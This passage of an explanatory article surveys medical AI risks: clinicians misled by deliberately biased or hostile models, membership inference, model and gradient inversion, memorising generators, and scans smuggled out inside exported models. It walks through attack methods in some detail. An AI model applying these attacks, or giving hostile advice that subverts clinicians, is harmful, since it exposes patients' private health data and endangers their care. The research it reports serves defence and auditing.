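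Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, also measured how clinicians did without AI. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of sudden breathing failure, with chest X-rays and test results. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

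Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. If p is the share of cases in which a model shows such a bias, the gains and losses cancel out when

2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p

which gives a p of about 0.20. By this rough estimate, a model could mislead clinicians in almost one case in five before their average accuracy fell below what they achieved alone. That average would be little comfort to the patients who set off the bias, such as those over 80, because nearly all the harm would fall on them.

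Chatbots can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, in which doctors trained in AI could choose to consult a chatbot's suggestions. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the doctors scored 84.9% on average when all six suggestions were correct, and 73.3% when the researchers had put errors into three of them. That is a difference of 11.6 points, although the newsletter gives it as 14. The effect on the three cases with errors was probably larger, about 23 points if scores on the other three were unaffected.

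In a randomised experiment with 225 physicians, the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% with a helpful AI to 49% with a hostile one (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*).

Doctors overrule AI in some settings. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested a fracture detector on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. The count leaves out cases in which most of the radiologists agreed with the AI, so it doesn't show how often they accepted wrong advice.

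### Do experience, explanations or warnings help?

Experience seems to help doctors notice wrong AI answers about images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine doctors checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels. The AI gave a false alarm on some scans that had no aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The mammography study also found less automation bias among very experienced radiologists, though they still showed some.

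Explanations of the AI's answers have helped clinicians less than supporters hoped. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with the heatmap and 11.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that some heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was estimating age and then decide to ignore the model.

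Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice. This group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly better than the other group's. The scores came from three language models made by different developers, so the method depends on those models not making the same error as ChatGPT. If an attacker had planted a false statement in the patient's record, all three might rely on it too, and the bad advice could get a green light.

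A second doctor may also miss an AI error if both doctors see the same AI result. In the fracture study, agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This helps when the AI is right, but it also makes doctors more likely to share the same mistake when the AI is wrong.

A hospital can keep the check independent by having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's answer. This reveals any disagreement, which a third person can then settle. But the doctors have to read every case in full, so the hospital loses much of the time the software was supposed to save.

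## Can an outsider tell whose records trained a model?

The attacks described so far aim to cause a wrong diagnosis. The insurer in the first section instead wants to learn whether an applicant's data was in a cancer dataset, and it needs the model to work normally. It submits the applicant's record, as any user could, and studies the answer. This doesn't change the model's diagnoses, so a doctor who checked them would not detect the attack.

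Security researchers use the term membership inference for an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was used to train a model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the attack and warned that it could reveal a patient's diagnosis. The attack indicates only whether the record was used, and recovering the record's content requires a different attack.

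### A test of the model's confidence

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data than about similar new ones. Suppose a model gives an 88% probability of pneumonia for the X-ray of a patient who did have pneumonia. An attacker cannot tell from this figure alone whether the X-ray was in the training data, because the pneumonia may be obvious. The attacker also needs to know what probability the model would have given if it had not been trained on that X-ray.

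Reference models provide an estimate. These are models for a similar task that the attacker trains or downloads. In the strongest version of the attack, half of them have the patient's X-ray in their training data and half do not. The attacker then runs a hypothesis test:

1. Convert each model's probability p for the correct diagnosis into a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), because logits roughly follow a bell curve.
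2. Fit one bell curve to the logits of the reference models trained with the X-ray, and another to the logits of those trained without it.
3. Query the target model once and calculate how likely its logit is under each curve.
4. Divide the first likelihood by the second, and conclude that the X-ray was in the training data if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the models trained with the X-ray have an average logit of 2.0 (a probability of 88%), the models trained without it average 1.0 (73%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model's logit is 2.0, that result is 7.4 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't. A logit of 1.5 would be equally likely in both cases.

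The attack AUC measures how well an attack separates people in the training data from people who are not. For a single record, it is the probability that a model trained with the record has a higher logit than a model trained without it:

attack AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the logits with the record in the training data, and μ_out and σ_out are the same without it. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the example, that value is 1.0/√0.5, or about 1.41, so the attack AUC is 0.92. The attacker has only one target model and one logit to judge, so with a cut-off halfway between the two means, they would be right 84% of the time rather than 92%.

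Researchers usually report a single attack AUC for a whole dataset, which can hide a patient whose records are easy to identify as training data. If one patient has an attack AUC of 0.90 and 99 others have 0.50, the average is 0.504. A developer who saw only that average would think the model was safe.

### Seven datasets, one patient at a time

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, calculated the attack AUC for individual patients in seven public research datasets.

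| Dataset | Contents | Records | Patients | Model's AUC at its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 0.851 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | 0.936 |
| FairVision | Retina images | 28,542 | 28,542 | 0.817 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | 0.872 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | 0.916 |
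| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 | 0.815 |

For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models were trained on any given patient's records and about 100 were not. They applied the formula to every record and used the highest result for patients with several records, reasoning that an attacker who recognises one record has recognised the patient. Overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not help with new patients, makes the attack easier, so they also took steps to limit it.

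The attack's AUCs for whole datasets were close to chance, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and the attack was nearly perfect for some of them.

An attacker may not have the full record. The emergency department models used 64 facts about each patient. Knolle and colleagues repeated the attack with only 20 that an outsider might obtain, including age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. They also repeated it with only one of the 12 signals in each electrocardiogram. The attack was less successful overall, but attack AUCs were still high for some patients.

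The researchers also attacked two trained models that anyone can download from TorchXRayVision, a software library for chest X-rays. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The only reference model was a third one from the same library, so the researchers did not have to train any models and could use an ordinary computer. Tested on 25,000 X-rays from each dataset, the attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65.

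These two figures are hard to interpret because, in each test, all the X-rays from the training data came from one hospital and all the others came from another. The attack may partly have detected differences between the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would face such differences too.

### Do larger models leak more?

Knolle and colleagues trained models of increasing size on the skin photographs and counted the records with an attack AUC of at least 0.95.

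| Model | Image size in pixels | Records with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The bottom row represents about 1,650 photographs. Diagnostic accuracy was also much higher for the last model than for the larger convolutional network. Knolle and colleagues connect the two trends using earlier theoretical work, in which a model has to memorise some unusual training examples to do as well as possible on unusual new ones. If that theory is right, accuracy on rare diseases requires some loss of privacy.

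The table is weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it looks. The hundredfold jump at the end came from using larger images with the same type of model. All the models also used training settings chosen for the smallest one, and the larger models might have leaked less with settings chosen for them. The photographs came from two public dermatology atlases without patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat each photograph as a different person. On the much larger CheXpert dataset, exposure also grew with model size but was generally lower. Most of the study used images of 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time, so it does not show how much a model trained on full-size hospital scans would leak.

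Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, separated the effect of size from that of training length. They studied a common way of building a diagnostic model, in which the developer leaves a foundation model unchanged and trains only a small final part, called a head, on its output. The foundation model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the head turns those numbers into findings. Askari and Golnari trained 200 heads on random halves of the patients, following the method of Knolle and colleagues. The table shows one set of runs on CheXpert with RAD-DINO, a foundation model for radiology. A linear head only weights and adds the numbers, while the others have a hidden layer of 8, 64 or 512 units.

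| Head | Passes through the training data | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| 64 units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| 512 units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The largest head exposed more than half the patients and was no better at diagnosis than the linear one. Stopping its training after five passes removed most of the extra leakage without reducing accuracy. The absolute figures may be inflated, because RAD-DINO's own training data included CheXpert images. The pattern was similar on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where the attack AUC was 0.692 with the linear head and 0.810 with the largest. But with another foundation model, BiomedCLIP, shorter training lowered the diagnostic AUC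 on those X-rays from 0.762 to 0.741.

The trade-off between accuracy and privacy is less strict than the skin photographs suggest. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) improved both on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday things. They set the attack to wrongly flag 0.1% of the pictures outside the training data as training pictures. It correctly identified 10.3% of the training pictures with an ordinary model, 2.7% when they added stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when they also started from a pre-trained model. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%. These results may not carry over to rare diseases, because CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of each kind of object and a hospital may have only a handful of scans showing a rare disease.

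### Which patients are most exposed?

Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest attack AUCs in each dataset and compared them with the dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often than expected. If they made up 10% of all records, they would make up about 23% of the most exposed ones. Records of Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and those of cancer patients 18% more often.

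The mammogram models estimated breast density and received no information about tumours. Even so, mammograms with findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. Mammograms of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common.

Most of the strongly over-represented groups contributed less than 20% of their dataset's records. When only a few scans look alike, each has more influence on the model than it would among thousands of similar scans, so its absence is easier to detect. Group size explained only part of the pattern, though, and the differences between racial groups in the mammogram data probably reflect differences in breast density. The comparison is also relative to each dataset, so the top 1% in one may be much less exposed than the top 1% in another.

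Askari and Golnari tested another possible explanation, that patients are easier to single out because models recognise their race, age or sex from the scan. A simple program could identify patients' sex from RAD-DINO's numbers almost perfectly, and their race with an AUC of 0.78, but how clearly the numbers revealed a patient's demographics did not predict how exposed that patient was. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the relationship was statistically equivalent to zero. On the other dataset, six comparisons for age did not meet that test, and in those, patients whose age was easier to identify were slightly less exposed.

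They then removed the demographic information that a simple program could read, though a more complex program could still work out patients' sex. The attack AUC for the largest head hardly changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. Diagnosis did become fairer in one respect. With BiomedCLIP, the models had called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, and the gap shrank from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Making a model fairer this way therefore does not necessarily make it more private.

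Askari and Golnari adjusted for group size and for how unusual each patient was, so their results do not contradict those of Knolle and colleagues. The patients whose records leaked most had many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike other patients', but these features left most of the differences in leakage between patients unexplained.

Askari and Golnari also found a weakness in scoring patients by their most exposed record. Patients with more X-rays looked more vulnerable, but the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged the scores for each patient's records or picked one record at random. The highest of ten uncertain estimates will usually be higher than the highest of two. This effect cannot explain the most extreme results, because 99% of patients scored below about 0.61 when the researchers assigned membership at random, leaving nothing to detect.

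### Clinical language models

To attack a language model, the attacker measures how well it predicts the words of a text. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' hospital records. The test used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from outside it. The attack AUC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside pairs, the attack correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs, or 146 for every 100 false alarms. Rewording the questions and answers made no real difference (1.59%), so an attacker would not need the exact text.

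This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers did not try reference models. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) tested attacks with and without one on ClinicalBERT, an older language model trained on hospital notes. An attack that used only the target model's predictions had an AUC of 0.662 for single notes. Adding a reference model trained on medical research papers raised it to 0.900. When the attacker combined all of a patient's notes, the AUC was 0.915 without the reference model and 0.992 with it. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) had also found that pooling a patient's notes increases leakage, but Nemecek and colleagues tested each question and answer separately.

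The ClinicalBERT experiment also supports the doubt about the two public X-ray models. For attacks on single notes without a reference model, the AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.812 when the notes outside the training data came from a different collection.

Attacks on language models are still improving. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes one that focuses on the words a model predicts least well and compares the results with a second model's. The attack beat the older methods on three small language models fine-tuned on clinical notes.

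### What would the attacker learn?

The most common objection is that the attacker must already have the patient's data. An attacker who has stolen a scan showing a tumour does not need a membership test to learn about the tumour. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, lists three requirements: access to the model, a record to test, and computers running models trained on similar data.

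A record's presence in a dataset can reveal more than the record itself. Knolle and colleagues mention a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone may not show that someone has cancer, but evidence that it was used to train this model makes it much more likely that they do. In a hypothetical example from TUM, a former cancer patient donates data to research and applies for private insurance years later. The insurer charges more because it has learned that the data was used to train a tumour model.

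For other models, membership reveals little. Knowing that someone's X-ray was in CheXpert shows only that they had a chest X-ray at Stanford Hospital. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, and that developers should ask how much an attacker needs to know beforehand. An attack that worked with a few basic facts would be far more worrying than one that required the whole record, so it matters that some emergency patients remained exposed when the attacker had only 20 facts about them.

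*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) criticizes the design of these experiments. Researchers normally train a model on a random part of one group of patients, then try to tell which patients were in that part. If everyone in the group has lung cancer, identifying the patients used for training reveals nothing new. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but most of the insurer's applicants don't have cancer, so a correct positive result would give the insurer new information. Nobody has shown how well the attack works on such a mixed group.

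*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that if a dataset includes everyone in a population, membership is no secret. If it includes only some people, a person can plausibly deny being in it, because the attacker's information might fit someone else. This argument is convincing when the attacker knows only an age and a few symptoms, but less so when the attacker has a complete scan, which is unlikely to match anyone else's.

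They also reviewed 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, few of them medical. They checked whether the target model avoided serious overfitting and came close to the best available accuracy, and whether at least 95% of the attack's positive results would be correct and an attacker would have the resources to run it. No attack met all four conditions. Only 12 of the 50 models with a known accuracy came within 5% of the best, so many published attacks were tested on models that a hospital would be unlikely to choose.

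Knolle and colleagues addressed some of this criticism in the medical audit. They worked to prevent overfitting, and their models came within a few percentage points of published results. Attacks also take less work than they did, since older ones could need more than 100 reference models and the one on the public X-ray models needed a single download.

### How often would a positive result be right?

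Most tests use equal numbers of people inside and outside the training data. A real list of candidates would probably contain few people from the dataset, and false alarms could then outnumber correct results. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, therefore judged attacks by their precision, the share of positive results that are right. If p is the share of candidates who were in the training data,

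precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Over three repeats, the attack on Askari and Golnari's largest head recognised 12.4% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an insurer tested 100,000 applicants, each with one record, and 1,000 of them were in the training data, the attack would flag 124 of those 1,000, miss the other 876, and wrongly flag 99 of the remaining 99,000 applicants. About 56% of the people flagged would therefore have been in the training data. With the linear head, the attack recognised 2.9% of the training records.

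| Share of candidates in the training data | Precision, largest head | Precision, linear head |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 76% |
| 1% | 56% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 3% |

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) accuses papers that announced a risk to healthcare data of ignoring this effect.

Even these figures may overstate the attack's success, because they apply only if the attacker can set the threshold to give exactly 0.1% false positives. An outsider has to choose the threshold using reference models, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that such thresholds often do not fit the target. On the CIFAR-10 model with stronger measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when 10% of the candidates were in the training data and 67% when 1% were. The attack also flagged different pictures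 when they repeated the training, so one positive result is weak evidence that a particular person's record was used.

How much a 56% chance matters depends on what the attacker wants. It would not prove in court that an applicant was in the cancer dataset, but it could be enough for an insurer to raise a premium, since the chance was only 1% before the test. The 99 applicants flagged by mistake would then pay more too. Jebreel and colleagues, who set the threshold at 95%, accept that weaker results can still give an attacker leads to follow up.

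Developers can restrict who may query a model, and Askari and Golnari's results suggest that they should also check whether a simpler head or shorter training would do. Keeping the records in separate hospitals during training does not help, because the attack works on the finished model. Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model, and they want developers to report risk for each patient instead of an average. Measuring each patient's risk requires training many copies of a model. The experiments on all seven datasets would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics card, mostly with small models and tiny images, so auditing a large foundation model in the same way would take far more computing time.

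## Can patients' images or notes be rebuilt from a model?

A membership test only works for someone who already has the patient's record. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover all or part of the content of training records from a model or from the updates that hospitals exchange while training it. The four main routes each require different access.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker may recover |
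|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | The model's answers and some facts about the patient, or the model's parameters | A missing fact, or a typical image of a disease |
| Gradient inversion | One hospital's training updates and the current model | Scans or records from that hospital |
| Extraction from a generative model | The ability to generate many images or texts | Copies of some training records |
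| Smuggling | An account in a secure research environment and permission to export a model | Any records the account can open |

Smuggling is deliberate, while the other leaks are side effects of ordinary training.

### A gene from a drug dose

The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. Researchers have published models that predict the dose from age, height, other medicines and variants of two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues used such a model in reverse to infer a patient's variant of one of those genes, VKORC1. They assumed that an attacker would know the patient's actual dose and background, such as age, race, height and weight.

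The attacker completes the record with each possible variant, runs it through the model, and favours variants that are common in the population and give a predicted dose close to the real one. Suppose a patient takes 25 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg.

| Variant | Share of patients | Dose the model predicts | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
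| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 7% |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | 42% |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 51% |

The attacker would guess A/A, although it was the least likely variant beforehand.

In the real experiment, which used a model trained on 2,644 patients, the attack was right up to 58% of the time. Guessing from how common each variant is would have been right 36% of the time. The attacker needed only the patient's dose, which is itself private medical information, and the ability to query the model.

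Most of the attack's success came from the real link between the gene and the dose, which the model is built to capture, rather than from a leak of the training data. The attack was only about four percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. A patient who refused to take part in the study would therefore be almost as exposed as one who agreed.

### A typical patient or an actual one?

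Model inversion can also produce images. The attacker starts with a random image and uses the gradient to change its pixels until the model is as confident as possible that the image shows, say, pneumonia. This is like making an adversarial example, but with no limit on how far the pixels may change. *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), notes the criticism that the result is only a representative member of the class. If each class is one person, as in face recognition, the result could be a recognisable face. But a pneumonia class may contain thousands of patients, so the result would at best look like pneumonia in general.

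In 2022, Haim and colleagues published an attack that tries to recover training images from a trained classifier's parameters. If certain kinds of network train for long enough, their parameters approach a weighted sum of contributions from individual training images. The attacker searches for images and weights that produce the same sum.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that this sum does not identify the images. In a two-layer network, an attacker could replace a correct image with two false ones by adding a pattern to one copy, subtracting it from another and giving each half the original weight. For example, a pixel of 0.5 contributes as much as pixels of 0.3 and 0.7 at half weight each. The total stays the same as long as the false images activate the same units in the network as the original and belong to the same class.

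The false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training images do not span all the possible directions in which pixels can vary. This is always the case when there are fewer images than pixels per image, as with 10,000 scans of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 50,176 pixels each. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a simpler example. Fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives y = x, but so does fitting one to (1, 1) and (2, 2), so someone who has only the line cannot tell which points produced it.

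The proof covers an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data. A real attacker would usually know that the images were chest X-rays and what range of values their pixels could take. In experiments by Refael and colleagues, the reconstructions were further from the real images when the attacker knew less about that range. The proof therefore shows a limit on what the parameters reveal on their own, but does not show that a model trained on X-rays is safe to publish.

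Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Wen and colleagues found no agreed definition of reconstruction or standard way to measure it. They define the goal as recovering the whole training set, so an attack that returned one woman's complete mammogram out of 100,000 would barely count as a success. Wynne counts an attack as partly successful if it shows what the training data looks like in general, even if no image matches a real one. Many published scores do not measure what matters to patients, which is whether any output matches a real person's record.

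### Matching an update to a scan

Hospitals that cannot pool their records can use federated learning to train a model together. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which calculates an update from a batch of its own records and returns that update. The server combines the updates and repeats the process. The records stay in the hospital, but whoever runs the server can study the updates.

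In some networks, the scan can be recovered from the update by division. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, studied networks whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit. When only one scan activates a unit, the gradient for each of the unit's weights is a pixel value multiplied by a number c. The gradient for the unit's bias, a constant added to its total, is c. If c is −0.4 and three pixels are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the update contains −0.08, −0.28 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives the exact pixel values.

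A larger batch mixes patients' scans together. If a second scan with pixels of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 activates the same unit equally strongly, the division gives the average of the two scans, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. But if another unit responds to only one of the scans, the attacker can recover that scan from it. The attacker can then calculate that scan's contribution to the whole update, subtract it and look for units where only one scan's contribution remains. With this method, a server that only observed the training recovered 94% to 100% of the everyday photographs in batches of up to 128.

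The attack works only if the network starts with this type of layer and the hospital sends its update after a single training step. Most image models start with a different type, but networks that read tables of test results often start with this one. The attack also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows from a table.

For other networks, the attacker starts with a guess, usually a random image. They calculate the update that this image would have caused, compare it with the real update and adjust the image to shrink the difference, then repeat this many times. Larger batches make the search harder. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an improved attack on vision transformers. With four images in a batch, the attack raised the similarity between real and reconstructed images from 0.126 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller with batches of 16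 or 32. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), doubling image resolution weakens such attacks more than doubling the batch size does, and well-trained models are also harder to attack.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, concluded that this kind of guessing is unlikely to recover images from modern, well-optimised models, even when an update comes from a single image. They gave the attacker generous help, including the correct labels. But they assumed that the server follows the rules and that the attacker has not trained a model on similar images, and most of the team work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

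That second assumption matters in medicine because anyone can download large collections of chest X-rays. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found that earlier attacks were impractical against a common way hospitals train models, but built one that worked. Valadi and colleagues point out that this attack relied heavily on knowledge of how medical images are structured. Valadi and colleagues' reassurance may therefore apply less to hospitals than to people training models on everyday photographs.

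Hospitals can also hide their individual updates through secure aggregation. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together, so the server sees only the total. If ten hospitals each use 32 scans, an attacker has to work from a total that mixes information from all 320.

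A dishonest server can defeat secure aggregation by sending different parameters to different hospitals so that their updates do not mix, as *ARES* (2026) describes. Hospitals may be able to detect this by inspecting the models they receive. But *Breaking the Privacy Promise* also reports detailed reconstructions despite secure aggregation, so hospitals should not rely on secure aggregation alone.

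Uncertainty about this risk has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded, without needing to find an actual leak, that the model updates might contain sensitive information that an attacker could reconstruct. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

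### Generators that copy their training scans

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic image, step by step. A hospital could use one to produce artificial scans and share those instead of real ones, but this protects patients only if the artificial scans don't copy real ones. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and generated as many scans from each model as it was trained on. They then looked for copies of the training scans, including flipped and rotated ones. The table shows the results for one of the two designs they tested.

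| Collection | Training scans | Training scans the model copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of heart arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

A copy here means a close match, which may lack fine detail. The researchers measured how closely each training scan resembled its nearest match among real scans held back from training. They set the similarity threshold so that 5% of these pairs would count as copies, then applied it to the generated scans.

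Some of the matches are therefore due to chance. For the heart and knee scans, chance probably explains more than 5%, because there were about four times as many generated scans as held-back ones, which gave more opportunities for a close match. The brain scans and X-rays had equal numbers of each, and there were still about six times as many matches as the threshold would produce by chance.

Larger datasets, smaller models and random changes to the training images reduced copying, but training for too long increased it. Among other types of generator, one produced reasonable X-rays without copying any training images, while another copied 58.3% of the knee scans, more than either diffusion model. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), two reviewers looked at the 100 most similar pairs of real and diffusion-generated neck X-rays and found no obvious copies.

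Dar and colleagues could identify the copies because they had the training scans. An outsider who downloaded the artificial X-rays would not know which half were copies of real patients' images.

### Repeated text and guessed diagnoses

Language models can also repeat their training text. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, describe an attack that generates a large amount of text and picks out passages to which the target model assigns a far higher probability than a second model does. Rare and unique passages are the most vulnerable, so in medicine the risk may be highest for patients with rare diseases. The review cites evidence that medical language models can reproduce patients' details. But *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* notes that simple probes failed to extract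 personal health identifiers from an earlier language model trained on clinical notes, although more advanced attacks might do better.

Aroua and colleagues argue that in working systems, the software around the model causes more leaks than the model itself. Even if the model has memorised nothing, a shared assistant may carry one patient's details into a conversation about another, or reveal records from a database it searches.

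A model can also reveal a diagnosis by applying general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis if the patient has a cough and is losing weight. But if it predicts tuberculosis from high blood pressure and knee pain because this patient had the disease in the training data, it has leaked memorized patient data.

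To separate the two, the researchers tested a foundation model trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, treatments and test results. They gave it the beginning of a patient's record, without codes that directly indicated the sensitive condition, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| What the attacker knows | Patients flagged for a mental health condition | Flags that were correct | Affected patients found |
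|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | – | 0% |
| First 10 codes | 8 | 89% | 0.4% |
| First 20 codes | 11 | 73% | 0.7% |
| First 50 codes | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing, and one who knew 50 codes already had a substantial part of the record. Many correct flags may also reflect ordinary medical reasoning. In a similar test for infectious diseases, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. A prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old was more suspicious because the record contained little except falls.

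The researchers then changed the patient's age in some of the flagged records. If the prediction disappears after a small change in age, the model may have memorised that individual. In the two examples they show in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions were similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. The test is imperfect because some diseases become much more or less common with age.

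The researchers also prompted the model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts produced worrying results, but in both cases the diagnosis in the prompt, such as a mild manic episode, already pointed to the sensitive condition. None of these cases clearly shows that the model memorised a patient, though the researchers tested only one model.

### Smuggling scans out inside a model

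Some health organisations let outside researchers work on records in a secure environment. The researchers cannot download the records, but they can ask to export a model they have trained. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) showed that a malicious user could compress scans and hide them in the exported file. The model serves only as a container, so the attack does not depend on what the model memorised.

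An exported model of about 300 MB held at least 100 scans, although 100 typical abdominal CT scans would take up around 5 GB uncompressed. The file's size would not look suspicious, since common image models often exceed 500 MB. The recovered scans were hard to tell from the originals and good enough to train another model. The exported model also performed its official task, outlining livers or brain tumours, well enough to justify the export.

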